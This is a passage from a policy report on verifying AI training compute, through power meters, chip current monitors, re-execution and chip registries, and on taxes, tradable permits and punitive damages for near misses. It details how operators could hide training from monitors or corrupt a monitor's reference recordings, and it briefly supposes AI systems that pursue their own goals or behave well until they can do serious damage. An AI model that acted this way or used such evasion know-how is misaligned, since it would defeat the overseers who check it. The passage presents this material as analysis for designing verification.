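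Banks and airlines already check their customers' identities, and the American government's 2023 order provided for cloud companies to do the same with foreign customers and to report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues proposed extending the checks to domestic customers with very large workloads and suggested that providers might also cut off customers who broke the rules. New York's law is narrower. It does not count a company that only hosts other developers' models as a frontier developer, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

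Reports from cloud companies would work best for developers that rent from an independent provider in a country with similar rules. Otherwise, a customer could move its training abroad or try to disguise the workload. Some leading AI companies own their data centres or partner closely with the companies that own them. Heim and colleagues want the reporting rules to cover companies that supply their own computing power. But such a company would file both the provider's report and the developer's, so a regulator that distrusted one would have little reason to trust the other without evidence from the data centre itself.

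## Inspecting data centres with power and other physical signals

A regulator that distrusts a developer's own figures could inspect the developer's data centre, but a full inspection would expose the software, data and models that the developer guards most closely. Power draw reveals much less and is cheaper to record, so the regulator could use it to decide which data centres need a full inspection.

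### What a full inspection involves

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early, detailed proposal. At random moments, each chip would store a short digital fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The operator would keep a *transcript* of every training run, containing the training data in order, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector would pick chips at random, check them for tampering, read the fingerprints and ask the operator for the transcript of the training run that produced each one.

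The transcript could be false, and repeating the whole run to check it would take as much computation as the original. The inspector would therefore repeat a few randomly chosen segments, a method known as *re-execution*. The inspector trains one saved version of the model on the recorded data and checks that the result is close to the next saved version. The match cannot be exact because small hardware errors build up. By 2023, researchers had found ways to fool similar checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still listed tests for false records among the problems to solve.

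The number of chips to inspect depends mostly on the share of chips a violation would use. If it used one chip in 100, checking about 230 at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. Shavit estimates that an owner of 100,000 chips would have to submit about 770 a year to catch runs well above 10^25 operations. To catch runs the size of GPT-3, which used about a thirtieth as much compute, the owner would have to submit about 24,000 a year. Monitoring ten million chips worldwide for runs of 10^25 operations would take about 232 inspectors if each could check 1,000 chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021.

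That labour may be acceptable, but the loss of secrecy is less so. Re-execution requires access to the model, its training data and the developer's methods, and anybody who copied the finished model could run it without paying to train it. Shavit proposes a *trusted cluster*, a small group of chips with no outside connection, where the operator can load its files and only the test results leave. In Baker and colleagues' version, the inspector supplies and guards the chips while the operator controls what leaves the room. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think a cluster that both sides trust would be hard to achieve.

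Saving copies also slows the operator's work, because chips pause during each save, and each intermediate version of a large model may take up terabytes of storage. Shavit notes that developers would accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one. He knew of no simple way to tell whether a chip was training a model or doing other work, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

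### Why put a meter outside the operator's control

Baker and colleagues consider six sources of evidence: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between them, external sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Features inside the chip would give the most complete record of what it computed. But the operator has the chip and can attack it, and existing security features have a poor track record. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

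An external power meter avoids much of this difficulty. The inspector can add it to an existing data centre without access to the operator's code or data, and its readings do not pass through any chip or software that the operator controls. The firms in Ecuador could offset a new signal of their revenue by reporting higher costs, but to change the readings of a trusted meter, an operator has to change how much electricity its chips draw, which usually costs more than changing a record.

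The operator still controls everything behind the meter, and may worry that the device is a spying tool. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides examine a simple, public design and limit how much data the device can send. They expect external sensors to suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. High precision might require a sensor for every chip, and therefore millions of devices. One sensor per rack of servers would be cheaper but less precise.

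### How much computation ran

Every operation uses energy, so total energy should limit the number of operations. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how tight this limit is when the operator is trying to deceive the inspector. They assume that the meter is accurate and the declared work really ran.

The limit is loose because energy per operation varies with the precision and values of the numbers, where the chip fetches them from, and the chip's voltage. On an Nvidia A100 chip, this energy ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Precision made the largest difference, a factor of 13.5. Even for 16-bit numbers, the energy ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

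Suppose an operator declares 10^15 operations on 16-bit numbers, which could honestly use anywhere from 1,100 to 2,190 joules. If they used 1,100, the operator could use another 1,090 joules on hidden work before the total looked suspicious. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, the lowest energy use the paper allows for hidden work, that would be enough for about 2.1 × 10^15 hidden operations, more than twice the declared number.

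Hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. Let u be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. Capacity here means the number of operations in the declared 16-bit format that the chip could perform in the whole period at full speed. With the measured values, the two limits are

**hidden share ≤ the smaller of 2.14u + 0.26 and 2(1 − u).**

The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about how much power the chip uses apart from its computing. The second limit includes a 2 because the chip can perform 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, which is why a hidden share can exceed 1. In the worst case, u is 0.42, so 58% of the period is free. At double speed, the chip could perform 1.16 times as many operations in that time as it could in the declared format over the entire period.

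This worst case assumes that all the conditions most favourable to the operator hold at once, which may not be possible. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also ran pairs of honest and dishonest workloads that used the same total energy. The dishonest workloads hid up to 0.41 of the chip's capacity. The most an operator could hide on this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16 of its capacity.

An inspector who knows more can tighten the limit. Each row below adds a condition to those above it.

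| What the inspector knows or assumes | Largest hidden share |
| --- | --- |
| The total energy and the number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at a known clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as the language-model computations tested | 0.071 |
| The chip never drops to the power level of a cold, unused chip | 0.059 |

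Re-execution helps because the inspector can measure how much power the declared work draws instead of allowing for the whole range it might draw. But the clock speed affects the voltage, and so the power, and no method of observing the clock speed without trusting the operator is ready for use. If the clock speed is unknown, re-execution leaves the limit at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the inspector's chips closely match the operator's. With chips from a different maker, it might be 0.54.

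The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 comes from an assumption about the hidden work rather than from anything the inspector can observe. The assumption has some justification, since the operations that used the least energy in the experiment multiplied zeros and so computed nothing useful. But Kimpson and colleagues tested only two arrangements of one language model's components, so 0.059 is best read as what a very well-equipped inspector might achieve.

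The difference affects how soon a data centre could secretly reach a compute threshold. In the earlier example, 5,300 A100 chips could perform 10^25 operations in ten weeks at full speed. If the same shares held for the whole data centre, it could hide that many operations in about 24 weeks at a share of 0.41, or in a little over three years at 0.059. The 24-week figure probably overstates the danger, because the hidden operations in the 0.41 test used 8-bit numbers, which Kimpson and colleagues do not consider a viable way to train a frontier model. However, they measured single chips and read the energy from each chip's own counter. A meter on the supply cable would also measure cooling and conversion losses, which would loosen the limit on hidden operations.

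### What kind of work ran

The timing of power use carries information that the total does not. When thousands of chips train a model together, they repeat a cycle about once a second, computing at high power and then drawing less while they exchange results. Serving users produces a more irregular pattern, because requests arrive and finish at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, built a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts, using a method from passive sonar. They tested it on simulated five-minute power traces. In each trace, either a large training run or inference dominated the data centre's load, with smaller training jobs in the background. The detector found at least 96% of the large training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed rhythm found 98% when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when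 it drifted substantially.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detector found only about a third of the runs. A billing meter that records hourly consumption would therefore be useless for this purpose.

Kimpson and colleagues also tested eight ways of disguising training at a total of 46 settings, and the detector still found at least 95% of runs at 43 of those settings. The strongest disguise hid training in 73% of five-minute windows and did not slow the chips down. But a small language model trained with it needed 93% more compute to reach the same result, or 81% more after careful tuning. Another disguise needed 267% more compute, and the detector took no more than six hours to catch every run that used it.

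Evidence accumulates as a run continues. Against the strongest disguise, the detector flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. The false-alarm rate was set at 0.1% per run, and the simulated rate was close to that. About one in eight of these runs would have escaped the test however long the inspector watched.

Disguising a run is worthwhile only if it costs less than the reduction in the expected penalty. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, 93% more compute costs about $65 million. If every flag leads to an inspection and a penalty, and the disguise lowers the chance of being caught from nearly 100% to 87%, it is worthwhile only if the penalty is above about $500 million. That threshold would be much lower for an operator that could predict which of its runs would escape detection. The 93% figure also comes from a model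 with 30 million parameters, and the cost for a frontier model could be quite different.

The larger uncertainty is that these traces are simulated. Kimpson and colleagues based the training traces on published measurements, but they built the model of inference themselves and have not checked it against real traces. Some harmless computing, including large batches of inference, may have a rhythm similar to that of training. They also did not test a disguise that would flatten the load at the meter. Such a disguise would not slow training, but the operator would have to buy and maintain equipment, and the inspector could add a second meter closer to the chips.

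An inspector also cannot use the rhythm of the power draw to tell a prohibited training run from a smaller one that the rules allow. The inspector would need to know how much computation the run used, and without re-execution, the total energy gives only a loose bound on that amount.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

A sensor close to the chip can record much faster changes than a meter for the whole building. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded a single Nvidia H200 chip running 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, reports that a classifier fitted to labelled examples identified training with 97% accuracy, even for model families that were not in those examples. When the work was disguised in one unfamiliar way, detection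 fell to between 48% and 88%, though a second test raised it to at least 98%. The disguises in that study slowed the chip by 28% to 69%.

Kimpson instead recorded only the work that an operator might declare, and flagged anything that looked different. This approach needs no examples of prohibited work, so the inspector does not have to anticipate every disguise. He clamped a current probe to the supply cable of one H200 and collected 23.4 hours of recordings. On the test day, the chip ran 188 usable episodes of training, each lasting from five seconds to four minutes, hidden within declared inference. The monitor detected all 188, with a median delay of three seconds.

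It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. However, the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and served a model for less than half an hour. It raised no false alarms while the chip was serving, but with so little data the true rate during serving could be as high as 6.3 an hour.

The monitor depends on its *reference*, the recordings of declared work that it uses for comparison. When the reference left out idle time in one test, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the chip's idle time. An inspector would notice this failure at once. In another test, the recordings used to set the alarm threshold included a type of work missing from the rest of the reference. The monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarm on declared work. The monitor also failed silently against one kind of hidden training when its reference was corrupted with a small amount of prohibited work.

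If deterrence works, a good monitor will rarely raise an alarm, so a lack of alarms does not show that the monitor is working. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the reference recordings, spread them over several days and regularly run known training to check that the monitor responds. When the reference came from a single session, the monitor flagged 29% of the same type of work on other days. The test runs should resemble the training that an operator might hide, because a faulty monitor can still detect obvious training.

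An alarm means only that the chip's work did not match its declaration. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly during harmless, undeclared non-AI work. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and not directly to a finding of guilt. This is the right way to use an alarm, because a legal presumption based on it would punish operators for harmless undeclared work such as weather forecasting.

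### How many inspections the signals could save

Targeted inspection cuts the number of visits to f/d of the number needed under random inspection, where f is the false-alarm rate and d is the detection rate. The table applies this ratio to the 100 sites that needed ten random visits per period.

| Signal and period | d | f | f/d | Visits instead of 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building's power, no disguise, five minutes | 96% | 1% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
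| Building's power, strongest disguise, five minutes | 27% | 1% | 3.7% | 0.37 |
| Building's power, strongest disguise, one day | 87% | 0.1% | 0.11% | 0.011 |
| One chip's current, hidden training, five seconds | 99.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.06 |

If these rates held in practice, the regulator could avoid more than 96% of inspections in every row. That is an upper bound, partly because the false-alarm rates come from simulations or from one chip doing a narrow range of work. Suppose 5% of compliant data centres regularly ran a harmless workload with a rhythm like that of training. The detector would keep flagging them, so f would be at least 5%, and f/d for the day-long test would rise from 0.11% to about 6%. Targeting would still be worthwhile, but it would take about 50 times as many visits as the rates in the table imply.

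False alarms also accumulate over time. One alarm every 8.8 hours is 2.7 a day. If alarms occurred independently, a rule that flagged any chip with at least one alarm would flag about 93% of compliant chips every day, so the signal would save almost no inspections. The day-long test of the building's power avoids this by combining all the day's evidence, and a regulator that monitored individual chips would need a similar rule.

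The detection rates may also be too high, because the disguises in the H200 test did not adapt to the monitor, and operators may find better ones for the building's meter. Meters also cost money, and somebody has to supervise the reference recordings. A signal may cost at most (d − f)c per site. A single meter on a building can probably meet that limit easily, because a full inspection is so expensive, but meeting it with a sensor on every chip is probably harder.

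### Checking declared inference

If regulators use deployed compute to supplement a training threshold, they need separate checks for it. An operator might understate how much inference it runs, or run a different model from the one it declared. The H200 monitor can detect work that looks unfamiliar, but it can't show how many users the chip served. It was tested with only one model, and an operator with many models would have to provide recordings for all of them.

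Shavit suggests checking which model is running by copying it from the chip's memory at random moments, as in checks on training. Baker and colleagues would also re-run random samples of declared inference on trusted chips to check that the declared model produces the recorded answers. The same input can produce slightly different answers on different runs, so the test has to allow for some variation.

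An inspector can then compare the declared work with the chips' total running time, a method called *compute accounting*. For example, 10,000 chips running for 30 days provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If re-execution shows that the declared work needed 6.5 million, 0.7 million are unexplained. If the chips average 40% of 10^15 operations a second, they could perform about 10^24 operations in that month's unexplained hours, a tenth of the EU's threshold.

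The chip may have been idle for some of the unexplained time, and a power meter can help confirm this. In the A100 experiments, Kimpson and colleagues measured between 63 and 96 watts when the chip was idle, while a fully loaded A100 draws about 370 watts. Power readings therefore help check the hours when the operator says nothing ran, since there is no work to re-execute. Re-execution in turn narrows the range of energy that the declared work could have used.

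These methods apply only to computers the inspector knows about, and anyone who has copied a model can run it elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep the model inside one data centre, then monitoring closely there. This could work for a model that a developer offers as an online service, but not for one it has published for download.

### Limits on links and registries of chips

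A regulator could also make large training runs impractical on chips intended for inference by limiting the speed of connections between groups of chips. Training needs fast connections because the chips continually exchange large amounts of data, whereas sending a text answer to a user requires very little data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. If each chip ran at 40% of a maximum of 10^15 operations a second, one group would take about six years to perform 10^25 operations.

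Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that limits on connection speed would probably require only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the operator's code. Inspectors would still have to visit to check that nobody had added faster links. The limits would also prevent the operator from using the affected chips for permitted large training runs, so they suit data centres that claim to do only inference. They would become less effective if methods of training over slow connections improved, as Scher and Thiergart expected.

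For a data centre with limited links, a power trace that resembles large-scale training would be easier to interpret, because the operator could not claim it was an authorised large run. The limit also reduces what the operator can gain by hiding spare computing time. A power meter can do little to enforce the limit, because it does not measure how much data crosses a link.

A chip registry addresses a different problem, that an operator might train a model in an undeclared data centre. Shavit proposes counting advanced chips at the factory, following each one to its buyer and recording the owner under the chip's serial number. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips. Inspectors could later ask to see a random sample of chips to confirm that their owners still had them. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use by 2023, and governments may never find all of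 them.

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because several small sites can increasingly work together as one. Inspectors could count the chips in each building and install cameras. Alternatively, servers around the world could verify a chip's approximate location by timing its responses, though this requires better protection against tampering. Baker and colleagues would check only random samples of chips and might exempt owners of only a few.

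A chip registry gives inspectors a total to compare with their other evidence. Without it, an operator could pass every power test at its declared sites while training somewhere else. The registry does not record what the chips are doing, so it cannot replace the power meters.

### Signals with unrelated errors

A building's power meter and a current probe on one of its chips both measure electricity use, so an unusual but harmless workload could easily trigger both. The second signal would then add little evidence. Missing chips or unexplained chip-hours are more likely to have a different cause, such as a clerical error.

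Suppose the power meter flags 87% of violators and 5% of compliant data centres, and a check of chip-hours independently flags 80% of violators and 10% of compliant data centres. If the regulator inspects only the data centres that both signals flag, it catches 70% of violators and inspects 0.5% of compliant sites. The inspection burden is then 0.7% of what it would be under random inspection, compared with about 6% using the power meter alone. The chip-hour rates are invented, since nobody has measured them, and the two checks would not be fully independent, because some violators would escape both for the same reason.

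Reports from staff are another signal that does not depend on the power supply. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4, excluding Microsoft's staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Tampering with a meter or moving chips out of a registered building could involve still more people, any of whom might report it. An operator could limit the risk of being reported by using a small, carefully chosen team. Automation would make that easier by reducing the number of engineers needed to train a model.

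## Charging AI developers by compute, tokens or near misses

A government that can measure how much computing a developer does could also charge for it, and let the developer decide how much computing is worth the price. In 2026 several American politicians and researchers proposed such charges. Most were worried about lost jobs, lost tax revenue or electricity bills, not dangerous models.

### What the 2026 proposals are for

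*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to distribute its costs and gains, and to pay for oversight. A tax meant to discourage harm needs a base that rises and falls with the harm, that officials can verify, and that the taxpayer can reduce. A redistributive tax can fall on profits, even if profits are not correlated with any harmful act.

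Much of the recent interest in taxing AI comes from concern about revenue. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) cites official estimates that the US government will collect $1.8 trillion in payroll taxes in 2026 and only $404 billion in corporate taxes. If software replaces employees, payroll tax revenue shrinks. The table lists four American proposals described in Bloomberg Government, Faivre and Cen, and Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026).

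| Proposal | What it charges | Stated purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Virginia's electricity tax | Each kilowatt-hour a data centre uses | A fair share from the industry, without higher costs for families |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | Large AI companies, once, in stock | A public wealth fund |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology firms, in a form not yet settled | Support for workers, infrastructure and the environment |
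| Tom Steyer's plan as a candidate for governor of California | A fraction of a cent per unit of data that large AI companies process | A public wealth fund |

Of the four schemes, only Virginia's tax is law, and none charges for training compute itself. The Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026) sets a rate of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour for two years from July 2026. The state keeps the first $600 million a year and refunds the rest to operators in proportion to what they paid. The effective rate therefore falls once data centres use more than about 55 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and would be 0.75 cents at 80 billion. Virginia also kept its sales-tax exemption for data-centre equipment (Wingfield, 2026, *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax*), so operators pay the new tax on electricity but no sales tax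 on chips.

Electricity use is a reasonable proxy for strain on the grid but a poor one for a model's danger, because the tax rate is the same for storing email as for training a frontier model. The tax is also too small to change many decisions about training. If A100 chips ran at 40% of full speed and drew 370 watts each, a training run of 10^26 operations would use about 82 million kilowatt-hours. The tax would be about $0.9 million, or a little over 1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated such a run would cost.

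### Taxing compute to raise money

The most careful analysis of compute taxes, Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), is about raising revenue. In the first of the two stages it considers, AI does most of the work but people still do most of the consuming. Korinek and Lockwood argue that the government should then mainly tax what people buy and use a compute tax only as a fallback, because taxing the machines that make those goods would discourage investment and leave less to share.

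In the second stage, autonomous AI systems own the capital and spend much of what they produce on their own goals. A tax on human consumption no longer reaches that output, so the government has to tax the AI's capital directly. In the model, people live off the revenue from a tax at rate τ. A higher rate gives them more this year but leaves less capital to tax later, so their consumption in year n is proportional to τ(1 − τ)^n. If people value each year's consumption at β times the previous year's, and their benefit rises with the logarithm of consumption, the best rate is

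**τ = 1 − β.**

With β at 0.96, the government should take 4% a year.

This formula omits the harm rate k because Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave out taxes meant to change behaviour, including those aimed at existential risk. Their conclusion that compute taxes belong mainly to the second stage therefore doesn't count against a safety tax. They also accept that, in today's economy, governments should tax activities that harm other people.

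### Whether the objections apply to a safety tax

In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that taxing compute would make drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection more expensive, since they all use it. *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, from the American technology think tank ITIF, adds that higher costs would slow adoption, particularly by small firms.

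This is a strong objection to raising revenue from compute when a broad consumption tax is available, but a much weaker one to a safety tax, which is supposed to change how developers produce AI. Against a safety tax, it holds only for harmless users. A weather service with a harm rate of zero would still pay, unless the tax applied only to very large training runs. Such a threshold would also answer most of Albrecht's complaint that nobody can define taxable compute without including laptops and phones. But Faivre and Cen call thresholds based on training compute brittle, and expect firms to restructure to avoid them.

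Albrecht also argues that compute may deserve a subsidy, because people who make and use it learn things that benefit others for free. This argument does apply to a safety tax, which should equal the expected harm minus those benefits. If a unit of compute does expected harm of 2 and benefits others by 3, the best charge is −1. Albrecht doubts that anyone can measure the benefits well enough to set a subsidy, and the expected harm is at least as hard to measure. A regulator can reduce the difficulty by charging only for the kind of compute it thinks most dangerous.

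The objection about relocation is stronger against a safety tax than against a revenue tax. ITIF reports that AI firms are already looking for sites in Brazil and Mexico as opposition to data centres grows in the United States. When a training run moves abroad, either tax loses its base, but a safety tax also fails to reduce the danger, since a model trained in Brazil can do as much damage in Virginia as one trained there. The move is therefore a cosmetic cut, in the terms of the earlier analysis. If half the fall in American compute reappeared elsewhere and did the same harm, the best charge would be half the harm rate, and lower still if the foreign sites were less careful. Faivre and Cen note that agreement between countries would help.

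Other objections concern only revenue. Albrecht quotes Korinek as saying that a compute tax would raise little money. ITIF calculates that tax revenue would fall only if labour's share of income dropped by five percentage points in a single year, whereas it has fallen by about 0.1 points a year over the past 73 years. That record may be a poor guide if AI replaces workers much faster than earlier machines did. A safety tax would have succeeded if it raised little because developers had stopped doing dangerous things.

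### Equal compute and unequal care

The main weakness of a flat compute tax as a safety measure is that it does not reward care. Suppose two developers each use $100 million of compute a year. The careful one imposes expected harm of $10 million on other people and the careless one $30 million. A 20% tax, which matches the average harm, collects $20 million from each.

Suppose the careless developer could reduce its expected harm to $10 million by buying another $10 million of compute for safety research. The research would save society $20 million in expected harm. Under the flat tax, the developer would gain nothing from the research and would pay $12 million for it. Under a charge on expected harm, the research would cut the developer's bill by $20 million, so it would do the research. The flat tax therefore lacks the substitution effect and makes safety research, one of the substitutes,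 more expensive.

Safety research already competes for chips. In the reference case of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), a frontier developer uses 50% of its compute to make models more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety. Exempting the 5% from a compute charge would avoid penalizing safety research, but would give developers a reason to relabel ordinary training as safety work. The two can be hard to tell apart because both involve training and testing the same models on the same chips.

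Faivre and Cen consider lower taxes for systems that do well on safety benchmarks. They warn that firms might pass the tests without reducing the risk much. Good tests would also be expensive. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on training compute, but a large flat tax on compute would make it the only factor in what a developer owes.

A small fee to pay for oversight is easier to justify. Faivre and Cen report that the 2026 federal budget gave the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI models, at most $10 million. Ten developers paying $1 million each would cover that. Compute is a fair way to divide the bill because large training runs create work for the regulator. A fee this small would hardly affect how anyone trains a model, so an error in the harm rate would do little damage.

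### Token taxes

Governments can instead tax the use of finished models. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge on model use at the point of sale. At 10%, a provider that bills $1 for tokens owes 10 cents. The tax is meant to reduce economic risks such as unemployment and lost tax revenue, not the risk of a catastrophe. Because the customer's country collects it, countries without their own AI companies would also receive money, and a provider could not avoid the tax by moving its data centre.

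A provider could under-report its tokens. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, and many models generate reasoning tokens that outsiders do not see. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model check the count in three steps.

1. In a *black-box audit*, the cloud company compares the reported count with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
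2. If that fails, the provider pays a *norm-based* tax, calculated from the average number of tokens for that type of model and language. Norway has taxed oil companies in a similar way.
3. If the norm also fails, auditors carry out a *white-box audit*, in which the provider has to reveal how the model generated its output.

The token count is already a proxy for the economic value of the work AI takes over from people. The first step is to check that proxy, the second is to charge an average instead, and the third is a full inspection. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet solved the technical problems in the first two steps. For now the scheme would depend on the third, which is the most expensive and exposes the most secrets.

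The norm also gives providers whose models use many tokens a reason to fail the first check. Suppose the norm is 1,000 tokens per request. A provider whose model uses 3,000 saves two-thirds of its tax if the auditors cannot verify the count, while one whose model uses 300 would rather prove its count. Setting the norm well above the average would reduce this problem, just as a high default charge encourages clean firms to measure their emissions.

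Much of this may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, the tax authority needs to know the price the customer paid, not the number of tokens, and tax authorities already know how to check invoices. Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting sales to businesses, and Albrecht points out that a token tax with that exemption is a sales tax or value-added tax on AI services.

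The exemption also means that the tax does not track job losses, one of the harms it is meant to address. A company that replaces its call centre with a chatbot pays nothing, while somebody who uses a chatbot to plan a holiday pays the full rate. This makes sense for raising revenue, but it does not discourage firms from replacing workers. Steyer's campaign told Bloomberg Government that his plan would instead apply to large-scale corporate use and not to consumers. That would track job losses more closely, but it would create the distortion that Korinek and Lockwood want to avoid.

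Irwin and colleagues prefer tokens to compute as a tax base because tokens have a more stable link to economic value. If a provider halves the operations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, a compute tax on that output falls by half, but the tokens can still replace the same amount of human work. Neither base is good for safety. A token tax charges the same for malicious code as for a shopping list with the same number of tokens. Faivre and Cen note that a token tax also misses the training of new models, and a company that runs a published model on its own chips buys no tokens. Irwin and colleagues list such companies among the unsolved problems and suggest tracking their chips.

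### Tradable compute permits

A government could also limit total compute and let developers trade shares of it. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a World Economic Forum article, Christoph proposes a cap on the compute used in high-stakes training runs. Developers would need a permit for each unit, and independent evaluations would determine how many permits a run required. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the system.

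Unlike a flat tax, this risk weighting rewards care. If a careful developer has a multiplier of 0.5 and a careless one 1.5, equal runs of 10^26 operations require permits for 0.5 × 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26 operations. But the reward is only as accurate as the evaluations used to set the multiplier. The scheme uses compute to measure the size of the activity and an inspection to estimate the harm per unit, so it saves much less on inspection than a simple compute tax.

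Christoph warns that "Compute is not harm" and that developers might split their work to stay below the thresholds. Another weakness of the comparison with carbon is that only total emissions matter for carbon, while a model's danger depends partly on how much compute went into training it. Under a cap on total compute, a hundred developers could each train a modest model, or one could buy all the permits and train a far more capable one. The market would favour whichever was more profitable. Charging more per unit of compute for larger training runs would help.

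*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes permits for a different purpose, to cut energy use and help smaller companies compete, and the permits therefore cover inference but not training. In the paper's model, a company weighs the benefit of more operations against the cost of each one, and a permit adds to that cost. In one version, the number of operations is proportional to one over the square root of the cost, so use would fall by 29% if permits doubled the cost. The number of free permits would change the company's profit but not its use of compute, because it could sell any permits it did not need.

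That result assumes a fixed allocation, but Bornstein and Bedi recommend giving a company more free permits as it performs more operations. A company that used exactly the benchmark amount of energy per operation would receive enough permits for everything it already does, and could expect more as it grew. The scheme therefore does more to encourage companies to save energy on each operation than to limit the number of operations.

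### A price or a cap

A tax fixes the price of compute and leaves the quantity uncertain, and a cap does the opposite. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). Uncertainty about the size of the harm does not by itself favour either, because the regulator has to use its best estimate for both. If the regulator is also unsure how developers will respond, the choice depends on how steeply the harm rises with compute.

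Suppose the first unit of compute is worth either 8 or 12 to developers, and each further unit is worth 1 less than the one before. The regulator does not know which starting value is correct. If every unit does harm of 4, the ideal quantity is 4 units in the first case and 8 in the second, and a tax of 4 per unit leads developers to the ideal quantity in both. A cap of 6 units misses it by two units in either case, which reduces the net benefit by 2.

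Now suppose compute is harmless up to 6 units and disastrous beyond that. A cap of 6 is right. A tax of 4 would let developers use 8 units if compute were more valuable than expected. A tax of 6 would prevent the disaster, but if compute were less valuable than expected, developers would use only 2 units and give up benefits worth 16.

A known danger threshold is a good reason for a cap, but nobody knows where the threshold lies for AI. If it could be anywhere between 10^25 and 10^28 operations, each additional unit of compute slightly raises the chance of crossing it, so the expected harm rises gradually, which favours a price. A regulator that cares most about avoiding the worst outcome might still prefer a cap, but it would have to keep tightening the cap because better training methods produce more capability from the same compute. It would also have to avoid issuing too many permits.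 Christoph recalls that the European carbon market issued too many at first, and their price crashed.

### Punitive damages for near misses

A charge can also depend on signs of carelessness. Bornstein and Bedi mention a deposit that a developer would get back with interest if its model caused no safety problems within a set period. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm small enough to compensate, but in a way that shows it could have caused one too large to compensate. Courts normally make a company pay for the harm it causes, but no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and there might be no court left to order payment. Developers therefore have too little reason to prevent such a catastrophe.

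Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $100 million. It also has a 1% chance of causing a related accident that does $10 million of damage. To make the developer bear the expected harm of the catastrophe, a court would have to add $10 billion to the compensation for the accident. The accident is the proxy, and $10 billion is the rate.

This proxy tracks the developer's care much better than compute does. If safety research halved the chance of both the accident and the catastrophe, the developer's expected bill would fall by half, even if the research used more compute. But a filter that prevented only the accident would save the developer as much as one that prevented both. Weil would therefore make the damages depend on how far measures against the catastrophe would also have prevented the accident.

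One objection is that a catastrophe may come without any smaller accident first. A system might behave well until it could do serious damage, so no case would ever reach a court. Weil accepts that liability would not be enough in that situation and that other policies would have to cover it.

A developer may also be unable to pay $10 billion. Weil's answer is compulsory liability insurance, which would make developers pay part of the charge earlier. An insurer that expected to pay for careless developers would want to inspect them and set their premiums accordingly. That would help only if insurers could offer enough cover.

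Critics can also ask how a court could estimate a 1 in 10,000 chance of something that has never happened. A regulator setting a compute tax would need a similar estimate, but earlier and with less evidence. Weil also sees an advantage in letting developers choose the precautions, since they know their systems best. But the estimate matters more in his scheme, because one jury's mistake could cost a company billions.

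American law is a further obstacle. Courts usually award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement Weil wants judges or legislators to relax. The Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is a thousand times the compensation. *TXO v. Alliance* (1993) leaves some room for argument, because the Court upheld an award 526 times the compensation and its main opinion considered the much larger harm that the defendant's scheme could have caused.

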